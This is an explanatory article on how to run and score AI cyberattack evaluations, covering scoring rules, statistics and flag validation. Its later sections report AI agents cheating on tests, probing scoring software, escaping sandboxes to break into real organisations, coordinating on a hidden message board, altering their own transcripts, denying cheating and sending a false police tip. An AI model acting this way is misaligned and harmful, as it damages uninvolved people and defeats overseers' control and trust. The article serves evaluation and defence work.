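A model that refuses to attack a network scores the same as one that doesn't know how. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-5 or "o"-series models because a safeguard in the public service stopped the models from carrying out attacks. Testers who want to measure capability therefore ask developers for versions that refuse less, or for access with the safeguards switched off.

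Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI two versions of it, one representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals on cyber tasks. CAISI's experts probed the launch version and switched to the other when it refused a request. In their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the two organizations tested closed American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters and monitors, disabled. These safeguards operate around the model and are separate from its training to refuse.

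Developers have reason to test a model without its safeguards, because safeguards can fail and a developer needs to know how much depends on them. A company that tested only the protected version could conclude that the model was weak when the filter had blocked it, and then decide that it didn't need the filter.

But the resulting score doesn't measure what a member of the public can do with the product, because the public versions of those American models have their safeguards on. OpenAI's protections for GPT-5.5 also include a monitor that watches conversations, enforcement against individual users and access levels that depend on trust. Stronger models may get stricter protections. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, reasoning that it was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. A model with a higher capability score could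 therefore give an ordinary user less help with an attack than a weaker model would.

Scores for open-weight models better reflect what the public can do with them, because people can download these models and run them without the developer's filters. In the joint assessment, the testers had not arranged a special version of Kimi K3, and its own safeguards still didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

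Reduced-refusal versions may still refuse sometimes, so testers should count refusals in every run. Anthropic counted them for Sonnet 4.5 and found no loss of performance. Excluding runs with refusals gives a better estimate of the model's capability, while counting them as failures better reflects how the product performs. To assess the product, testers should repeat the test on the public version with all safeguards on, and record whether each failed run ended in a block, a refusal or the model getting stuck.

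### What a report must state

Stating the basic conditions takes very little space. Under one of its charts comparing open and closed models, AISI explains that the scores are average success rates on 70 tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For a multi-host test, a reader needs the following before comparing two scores:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting, since AISI saw a later version of Mythos Preview complete The Last Ones twice as often as an earlier one
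- the scaffold, including what it does on the model's behalf, how it shortens a long record and whether anyone built it for these particular networks
- the tools, and whether the model had internet access or source code
- the version of the network, the starting access and any defences
- the full instructions, including hints and any rule about when to stop
- whether the model could submit more than one answer, and what it learned after each
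- the token limit per attempt and what counts towards it, along with any limit on time, rounds or money
- whether scores were still rising at the limit
- the number of attempts each model made at the full limit, and whether the score is an average or the best result
- which safeguards were on, how many runs ended in refusal and how the tester counted them
- any help from a person during the run

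## Scoring a run and summarising many runs

After the runs, the tester has to turn long logs into a few numbers by deciding what earns credit within a single run and how to combine runs that ended differently. These choices matter as much as the conditions of the run, because they can make a model look weak or very strong on the same logs.

### One set of runs, three scores

In an invented example, a tester runs a model ten times on the two-host network from earlier, where the flag is on a file server behind a web server. The model enters the web server in 8 runs, gains root there in 6, reaches the file server in 4 and reads the flag in 3.

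The model read the flag in 3 of 10 runs, a success rate of 30 percent. If the tester gives a quarter of the credit for each of the four stages, the model earns 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 21 quarters out of a possible 40, an average of 52.5 percent. If a single success is enough, the task counts as a pass, as it would for a model that read the flag in all ten runs.

| Stage (invented data) | Runs that got there | Share of all ten runs | Share of the runs that passed the previous stage |
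|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the web server | 8 | 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Gain root on it | 6 | 60% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Reach the file server | 4 | 40% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Read the flag | 3 | 30% | 3/4 = 75% |

The last column shows the conditional rate, which is how often the model got through a stage once it had the chance to try. The four conditional rates multiply to the success rate:

8/10 × 6/8 × 4/6 × 3/4 = 3/10

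Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so this works whether or not the stages are independent. It requires that no run skipped a stage, for example by reaching the file server without root on the web server.

Conditional rates, which count only the runs that reached a given stage, are the best guide to where a model gets stuck. The model moved to the second host in four of the six runs that reached that stage, and read the flag in three of the next four. The difference between these rates means almost nothing with so few runs. Reading the flag has the lowest success rate across all ten runs because that rate also counts the runs that failed earlier.

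### Flag or no flag

The simplest and most common rule scores a run 1 if the model returns the flag and 0 if it doesn't. Only four of the 19 benchmarks in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) give credit for partial progress. Ghanem lists easy automatic grading as an advantage of CTF tasks, which matters to an institute that may have only a short time with a model before its release.

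In the invented example, seven runs score zero. In two of them the model never got into the web server, while in another it was already on the file server and only had to read the flag. When most models fail a task, evaluators using this rule can't tell those that nearly finished from those that never started, and they get no warning that a model is getting close.

There are still good reasons to keep the flag-only score. An intruder who gets most of the way to the data doesn't have it, and partial progress is easier to exaggerate than a captured flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on ExploitGym, which tests attacks on single programs and gives no credit for partial control of a program's memory unless the model can go on to run its own code. But a flag-only score gives full credit for a flag reached by a shortcut, unless someone checks how the model got it.

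### Checkpoints and the furthest step

Checkpoints give credit for intermediate results, such as a working login or root access on the first host. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) defines eleven milestones and compares each attack by hand with the known solution. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) also groups each task's milestones into phases shared across tasks, so readers can compare where models fail on quite different tasks. It gives no credit for repeating a failed attempt or claiming success without evidence.

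Another rule scores the furthest step the model reached. On a fixed route with no skipped steps, this equals the number of steps completed, which AISI averages and plots against token use for The Last Ones. But a model that completes steps 1 to 3 and then reaches step 7 by a different route has a furthest step of 7 and only four completed steps. Counting steps penalises the model for skipping work it didn't need to do, while using the furthest step credits it with skills it never showed.

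Both scores weight every step equally, even though one step may take a human expert five minutes and the next an afternoon. Suppose an expert in the invented example would need one hour to enter the web server, one to gain root, six to reach the file server and two to read the flag. Weighting the checkpoints by these hours lowers the average credit from 52.5 to 44 percent. If those stages instead took six, one, two and one hours, the average for the same runs would be 65 percent.

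Average credit also depends on how finely the designer divides the route into checkpoints. If the designer splits the break-in to the web server into four checkpoints, and the same eight runs pass all of them, average credit rises to 64 percent (45 of 70 checkpoints) although the model did nothing differently. A score of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model did half the work, and averages from two different networks aren't comparable.

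Checkpoint scores can rank two models in the opposite order from their success rates. A model that captures the flag in three runs of ten and never gets into the web server in the other seven averages 30 percent, while one that gains root on the web server every time but gets no further averages 50 percent with no flags. The first model is the greater threat to data on the file server. Checkpoint scores should therefore be reported alongside the success rate, not in place of it.

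If a tester combines checkpoints from several runs, a model can get credit for a combination that it never achieved in one attempt. For ExploitBench, which tests attacks on a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI counted every capability that GPT-5.6 Sol had shown in any of five attempts and divided the total by 16. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the rule so that full control in any attempt earned all 16 points. Together with some changes to the test software, this slightly raised scores. A reader who compared the two system cards without noticing the change would attribute some of that rise to the model.

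### Who decides that a checkpoint was reached

A program can verify some checkpoints directly, as with the marker files in AgentCyberRange. Others leave no such trace, so somebody has to read the log. This is slow and takes expertise, so testers have begun to give the work to language models.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, documented this kind of judging unusually well. Their benchmark, DeepRed, has ten public challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each with one target machine, so it doesn't test lateral movement. They took the checkpoints from people's write-ups of their solutions. After a run, one model condenses the log into a summary. Another uses the summary to mark each checkpoint as reached or missed, based on the result and not the tool the agent used.

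To test this method, four people marked a total of 60 logs, with two people on each. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because agents miss most checkpoints. The agents in DeepRed completed about 18 percent of them on average, so a judge that marked every checkpoint as missed would be right about 82 percent of the time but have a kappa of 0.

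The human markers agreed well with each other, with an average kappa of 0.78. The best pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached 0.72 against the human marks. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with the human marks less than chance would predict, with kappas from −0.11 to −0.33. Three of those judges did reasonably well with summaries from Gemini 3 Flash, and the fourth reached 0.49, so the main problem was probably the summaries, since a judge can't recover evidence that a summary drops or garbles.

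This limits what a tester can gain by using several judges. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for investigating machines after a break-in, averages its scores over three model judges. Averaging reduces errors that the judges make independently, but it wouldn't have helped with the bad summaries in DeepRed, which misled every judge in the same direction.

The figure of 0.72 is probably also slightly too high. It is the best result from twelve combinations compared on the same 60 logs, so some of its lead may be luck. Those logs came from only three models, while the benchmark covers ten. A judge that is accurate on one model's logs may be less accurate on another's, especially if the second model's logs often contain false claims of success. DeepRed prompts the agent to reflect on its progress every five steps and uses these reflections in the summary. They help to explain what the agent was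 trying to do, but they also contain unverified claims that a summariser may repeat as fact.

With this method, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the best average completion, 35 percent over three runs of each challenge. MiniMax-M1 came next at 22 percent. A fair amount of judging error would not change which model came first, but it could change the order of the four models between 20 and 22 percent. The team limited each run to 60 steps and excluded expensive models, so the 35 percent is poor evidence of what the strongest models can do now. Scoring only by flags would have been even less informative, since no agent captured a root flag on these challenges in preliminary testing.

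The write-ups can also introduce errors. An author may leave out a step or describe only one of several solutions, and the checkpoints will then omit the same things. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route when a challenge has more than one. That was manageable with ten single machines but would be much harder on a network of 20 hosts, because the designer may not know all the routes.

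A stricter rule about evidence helps. In *ReproBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws, the model judge gives credit only if it can point to a specific file or output in the agent's workspace. It can still give 25, 50 or 75 percent of the points for an item with weak evidence, so the score depends partly on its judgement. For a multi-host test, it makes sense to have programs check access to each host and use a model judge only for the rest. A person should then re-mark a sample of logs from every model in the comparison, and the tester should publish how closely the person's marks agree with the judge's.

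### Time and cost per success

Some testers also report how long a model took or what it spent. The time depends on what counts as finishing. In a test on a browser rather than a network, GPT-6 Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts then found that the build lacked some of the released version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours, so Astra's time to success was 29 or 41 hours, depending on which version counts.

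Average time also looks better than it should if the tester includes only successful runs. Suppose the three successful runs in the invented example took 2, 3 and 4 hours, and the seven failures each ran to a ten-hour limit. The successful runs averaged 3 hours, but all ten runs took 79 hours in total, or about 26 hours per flag. The tester couldn't know in advance which runs would succeed, so they had to wait for the failures too, unless they ran them in parallel.

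Cost per success includes the cost of failed attempts. Irregular found that it was 2.7 times lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 on its CyScenarioBench tasks, according to OpenAI. The average success rate rose from 9 to 26 percent, a factor of 2.9, which could account for the whole fall even if attempts were no cheaper. Irregular estimated that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both. The estimate therefore compares how many tokens the models used per success, and a buyer would have to adjust it for actual prices.

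The measure is undefined for a task that a model never solves, because it divides by the number of successes. An average over solved tasks therefore leaves out the hardest ones. A stronger model that solves one of these at great expense can have a worse average than a model that failed it.

### One success in sixteen attempts

OpenAI's results on its own cyber range depend on the rule for combining runs. The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 covers fifteen scenarios, many of which require moving between hosts. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if at least one trial succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15, or 93 percent. The one it failed involved forging a trusted certificate and intercepting network traffic.

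To see what a pass means, let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that fails nine runs out of ten (p = 0.1) still has about an 81 percent chance of passing if one success in k = 16 independent runs is enough, since 1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81.

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of a pass in 16 attempts |
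|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

So the rule separates models that can almost never do a task from those that sometimes can, but it hardly separates a model that succeeds a quarter of the time from one that always does. OpenAI did not publish the number of successful trials for each scenario, which would have shown that difference without any more trials.

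A pass can also appear or disappear by luck. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the scenarios and the newer GPT-5.4 passed 11. The difference is one scenario about getting past a firewall, which GPT-5.3-Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed and GPT-5.5 passed again. A model that succeeds on a constant 10 percent of attempts would fail such a scenario about 19 percent of the time, so this single reversal is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was worse at it.

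The rule is reasonable for some questions. An intruder who can retry easily and unseen needs to succeed only once, and a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability should want to know whether it succeeded at all. If failed attempts raise alarms, the success rate of the first attempt is more relevant. OpenAI reported pass@1, the average success rate of one attempt, for CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. It reasoned that consistency affects the cost of finding flaws and the chance of avoiding defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

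A tester who has made n attempts, with c successes, can estimate pass@k for a smaller k by asking how often a random selection of k of those attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the invented example, with 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71 percent. Putting the observed 30 percent into the simpler formula gives 66 percent, because that formula tends to give estimates that are too low in small samples.

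Even when a score uses a standard formula, its description has to be exact. For its single CTF challenges, OpenAI ran 16 attempts and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". This wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI chose the 12 most favourable attempts. If it did, a model that succeeded once in 16 attempts would score 100 percent, whereas the formula above gives 75 percent.

More attempts also use more tokens. OpenAI handled this well on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, where it reported the pass@4 score against the total tokens from all four attempts. Without that total, a model with four attempts can look better than a model with one because it had four times the token budget.

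### The same model on CyScenarioBench

On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's private set of long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 tasks (64 percent) at least once, but its average success rate was 26 percent. The 64 percent figure is the better one to compare with the 93 percent on OpenAI's range, since both count a task as solved after a single success. The remaining difference between 64 and 93 percent probably reflects harder tasks on CyScenarioBench, though the number of attempts may also have differed.

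| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on the solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 11 | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later set | 6 of 10 | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, later set | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

The last column follows from the other two if every task counts equally. GPT-5.5 averaged 26 percent over eleven tasks, which is the same total as 41 percent over seven tasks and zero over the other four. So even on the tasks it could solve, GPT-5.5 failed more than half the time.

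The two measures can change by different amounts. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of solved tasks rose by two while the average nearly tripled, because the newer model was much more reliable on tasks within its reach. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven tasks, the same number as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports that one of them was a task GPT-5.5 had not solved. If both counts are right, Sol must also have failed a task that GPT-5.5 had solved, and neither change shows in the total. The set had shrunk to ten tasks by the time Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, so only the last two rows of the table allow a fair comparison with Astra.

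A tester should calculate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results. A common mistake is to put the average success rate over many tasks into the formula, which gives too high a figure when the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task here had a 26 percent success rate, five attempts at each would solve about 78 percent of them, and 16 attempts would solve 99 percent. But GPT-5.5 left four of the eleven tasks unsolved. Some tasks were fairly easy for it and others were beyond it or nearly so, and further attempts add little when the success rate is close to zero.

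Neither measure explains why runs fail, so Irregular also records how they go wrong, for example when the model takes a wrong branch, follows a plan that leads to a dead end or acts on an outdated understanding of the network. Two models with equal averages may need quite different improvements before they become dangerous.

### What ten runs can show

Long runs are expensive, so testers often make only ten. The observed success rate is then a rough estimate of the true rate, the rate the model would have over a very large number of runs under the same conditions. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. If testers repeated the whole set of runs many times, at least 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

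The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the probabilities of success and failure. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the true rate at which a model would have only a 2.5 percent chance of doing this well or better. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5 percent chance of doing this badly or worse. Many testers use a textbook approximation instead, where p̂ is the observed success rate and n the number of runs:

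p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

| Successes | Textbook approximation | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 74% to 100% |

The approximation fails badly when a model succeeds or fails in nearly every run. After ten failures in ten runs, it implies certainty that the model can never succeed, yet a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6 percent of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on 80,000 simulated sets of results with known true rates. Even with 100 observations, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

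Published results for cyber tests have this flaw too. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that the model's pass@5 on UK AISI's expert-level single tasks is 90.5 percent, plus or minus 12.9, which puts the upper end above 103 percent. These figures are consistent with applying the textbook approximation to 19 tasks solved out of 21, for which the exact interval is about 70 to 99 percent.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson, along with the Bayesian Jeffreys interval. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval is 11 to 60 percent. The exact and Wilson intervals differ little compared with their width, and for a decision about risk it is safer to overstate the uncertainty slightly, as the exact interval usually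 does.

With intervals this wide, a higher success count is only weak evidence that one model is better than another. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that the model succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. Both results are compatible with any true success rate from 7 to 45 percent. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37 percent of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these 20 runs alone can't establish it.

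Scoring checkpoints doesn't make up for having few runs. The invented example has 40 checkpoint results, but the four from each run depend on each other, since a model that never enters the web server misses all four. Treating all 40 as independent gives the 52.5 percent average a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 8 percentage points. Calculating it correctly from the ten run totals gives about 13 points.

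Repeating the same scenarios has a similar limit. OpenAI ran fifteen scenarios 16 times each. The 240 runs are plenty to estimate the model's success rate on those scenarios, but they cover only fifteen networks, which OpenAI didn't draw at random from real companies. A tester learns more about how a model does on networks in general by adding networks than by adding runs.

For a single network, the precision of the measured success rate depends mostly on how many runs the testers can pay for. If the true rate is about 30 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 runs, and to within 5 points more than 300. Few testers will pay for that many on a range that uses 100 million tokens per attempt. They can still publish "3 of 10" instead of "30 percent", so that readers can calculate the confidence interval.

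## Checking how the flag was obtained and keeping the test contained

A success rate depends on the assumption that a model with the right flag broke in to get it. In the two-host example, the model should go through the web server to reach the file server and read the flag there. But it might remember the flag from a published solution, find it online or guess it. It could also find a copy the designer left on the web server by mistake, or take the flag from the software that runs the simulation. A program that only compares the submitted string with the correct flag gives full credit in all of these cases.

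### Where 1,056 flags came from

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 240 challenges came from four public benchmarks, including Cybench. Each attempt could cost at most $3.

The CTF-ABACUS method puts the model's commands and the responses in order, then looks for the first step that actually exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the flag came from the target after a real exploit, the model got it through an attack. If it came from the target without one, the model probably found it exposed. A flag can also come from an outside source, or appear in the model's reasoning with nothing in the record to support it.

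A program can find where the flag first appears, but deciding which step was a real exploit takes judgement. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore judged every attempt independently. People then examined all 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's reasoning. The tested models recovered 1,056 flags. In the following breakdown, which uses Claude's judgements, the counts of 770 and 8 are calculated from the published figures.

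| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found it exposed, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered it | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Guessed it, got it from a leak in the run, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

In some tests, such as cryptography puzzles, a model may legitimately work out the flag by reasoning. In a multi-host test, this would be a warning sign, because the model should not be able to deduce a random string stored on a file server.

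If only flags from demonstrated attacks count, every model's score falls by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points. Milner and colleagues give these figures as percentages, but they must be percentage points, since 27 percent of all the flags fail this standard. Across all usable attempts, the success rate drops from 76 to 55 percent, or to 64 percent if flags that models worked out by reasoning also count.

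Stricter scoring also changed the order of the models. On Cybench the change was small, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical. On challenges from the training site Hack The Box, the two rankings were unrelated (−0.06). The models recovered most of the flags there, so their scores were probably close together and small changes could reorder them.

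A benchmark can be hard without being sound. Cybench had the lowest recovery rate of the four benchmarks, but 31 percent of the flags that models recovered on it were supported by neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning. On CTFTiny, a smaller set, the figure was 8.6 percent.

These results depend on the judges, who had no official solutions to compare the attempts with. Security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 percent of the verdicts that a model had carried out a real attack and 86.7 percent of the verdicts that it hadn't. This agreement is high enough to show that the problem is common, but not to settle a dispute about a single flag. The benchmarks also consist of separate challenges, so the shares may be quite different on a network of many hosts.

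In two of the runs that the team describes in detail, a network fault kept the model from reaching its target. DeepSeek V4 Pro called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag without having seen it anywhere in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 found the organisers' solution online and copied the flag from it. Both runs counted as successes under ordinary scoring.

### Remembered methods

Only 17 of the 1,056 flags came from memory or an outside source, but this count doesn't rule out a larger effect from contamination (a model's exposure to the answers, usually in training). CTF-ABACUS checks only whether the model carried out an attack, so a model that remembers a published solution and follows it step by step still gets full credit.

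Other evidence suggests a larger effect. *CTFusion* (2026), cited by Milner and colleagues, reports that agents solved 14.4 percent of the challenges in a reused public benchmark but only 6.3 percent in live competitions. Some of that gap may come from harder challenges in the competitions. In the same work, web search raised one agent's score from about 12.6 to 24.1 percent, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

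A tester can generate a new random flag for every run so that the model cannot have memorized it. Memorized methods are harder to guard against, which is a reason to use private networks. If the model has internet access, the tester should also record every page it opens.

### Breaking the rules of the test

An exposed flag is the designer's mistake, but models also take shortcuts that the rules forbid. On 21 July 2026, AISI published an analysis of such shortcuts in its own cyber tests, where each task has a defined scope. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was out of scope or against the rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

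An automated monitor examined the runs of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, including the ones they were running on, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

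These figures count attempts, including failed ones, and are probably too low because the monitor can miss cases. They don't mean that AISI's published scores are wrong by the same amount. AISI staff also read the records by hand for every capability result they publish. They know of no successful cheat in those results, but they can't rule out having missed one.

The record of what a model did is better evidence of how it got the flag than the model's own account. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. A model's written reasoning isn't much better evidence, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

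### When a test reaches real systems

A model that looks for the flag outside the test can harm uninvolved people. The largest known case began in early July 2026, when OpenAI tested models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of attacks on single programs. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other and no general internet access. Some exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained root on one of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

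Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

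Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The flags were also weak evidence of success. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking its target. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how a flag was obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it had described the aim as getting test solutions.

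The message board also made the statistics unreliable. The usual formulas for pass@k and confidence intervals assume independent attempts, which agents aren't making if they share their discoveries.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to analyse them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The main findings are still fairly reliable, because OpenAI's report describes the same message board, impossible tasks and confusion about scoring.

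OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but hadn't switched them on for these runs. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also isolating its test machines more strictly and training models to stop and report the problem when a task seems broken.

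After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes capture-the-flag challenges in which the flag was on another machine in a network that Irregular had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

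The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the early part of each run, when the models had good reason to believe what they had been told, but less so for Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

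The case closest to a normal multi-host test happened at AISI in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 Mythos 5 runs, and the tenth was a GPT-5.6 Sol run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. The maintainer rejected it.

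In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within scope. This doesn't fully explain why agents went out of scope, because agents with the correct information sometimes did so too. AISI is now adding finer controls on network access, live monitoring and further checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

A test doesn't have to involve hacking to cause trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

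- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of its own web-browsing tool

Some cases involved US government websites. Viviani (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* that Claude posed as someone with information about an unsolved killing and sent the police a false tip. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A monitor that checks only for break-ins could easily miss a false statement on an ordinary web form.

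### What a reviewer should ask for

The model's instructions should include a written scope that lists the systems the model may attack, whether it may use the internet and for what, and a requirement to stop and report if the task seems impossible. Anthropic's instructions put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the company thinks a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Models sometimes break explicit rules, so a scope can't replace isolation, but reviewers need one to determine whether a run broke the rules.

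Testers should confirm isolation with an actual check rather than rely on a diagram or a vendor's assurance. Shortly before the runs, they should try to reach systems outside the test from every machine the model could control, including any that an outside company operates. They should also check that runs can't communicate with each other, directly or through a shared service. If the model needs internet access, they should explain why and limit it to what the task requires.

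The reviewer should also ask how the tester generates the flags. They should be random, different in every run, and impossible to calculate from public code. Different flags also help to detect leaks. If the model submits run 3's flag in run 7, information has passed between the runs.

Alerts need to arrive during the run. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. OpenAI believes its existing monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A reviewer should ask what triggers an alert, who receives it and whether that person can stop the run at any hour.

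Reviewers should check the transcript of every run that returned a flag, because those runs determine the score. They should also check the failed runs, at least with an automated monitor, since a model can do harm without finding the flag. A small random sample is likely to miss rare incidents. If Anthropic had read a random 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts in its first review, it would have had only about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six affected runs.

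Even a large search can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first review overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic didn't find until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

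Simple automated searches are also poor at judging how a model got a flag. Milner and colleagues tried classifying flags by keywords in the command that first produced them, but this method marked 28 percent of the flags from real attacks as suspicious and 29 percent of the unsupported ones. The same command can be honest analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another, so the reviewer needs to see the whole sequence.

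The transcript may be unreliable. METR found that agents had altered the record of some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. The alterations it noticed were small tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. The tester should therefore keep logs where the model can't change them and compare the transcript with a separate record of network traffic.

### How an invalid run should count

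Suppose a review of the ten runs in the two-host example finds three problems. In one of the three successes, the model found a copy of the flag that the designer had left on the web server. In one of the seven failures, the file server never started. In another failure, the model broke a written rule by attacking the scoring software, but the attack did not work. The score depends on how the tester handles these three runs.

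| Treatment of the three runs (invented data) | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignore the review | 3/10 = 30% |
| Count all three as failures | 2/10 = 20% |
| Leave all three out | 2/7 = 29% |
| Leave out the two that the tester spoiled and count the rule-breaking as a failure | 2/8 = 25% |

The treatment in the last row is usually the fairest. A run in which the server never started doesn't show whether the model could have reached it, and a run with an exposed flag doesn't show whether the model could have got the flag properly. The tester should fix both faults and replace those runs. If the exposed copy was there in all ten runs, the tester should repeat all ten, because leaving out only the run in which the model found it would bias the score.

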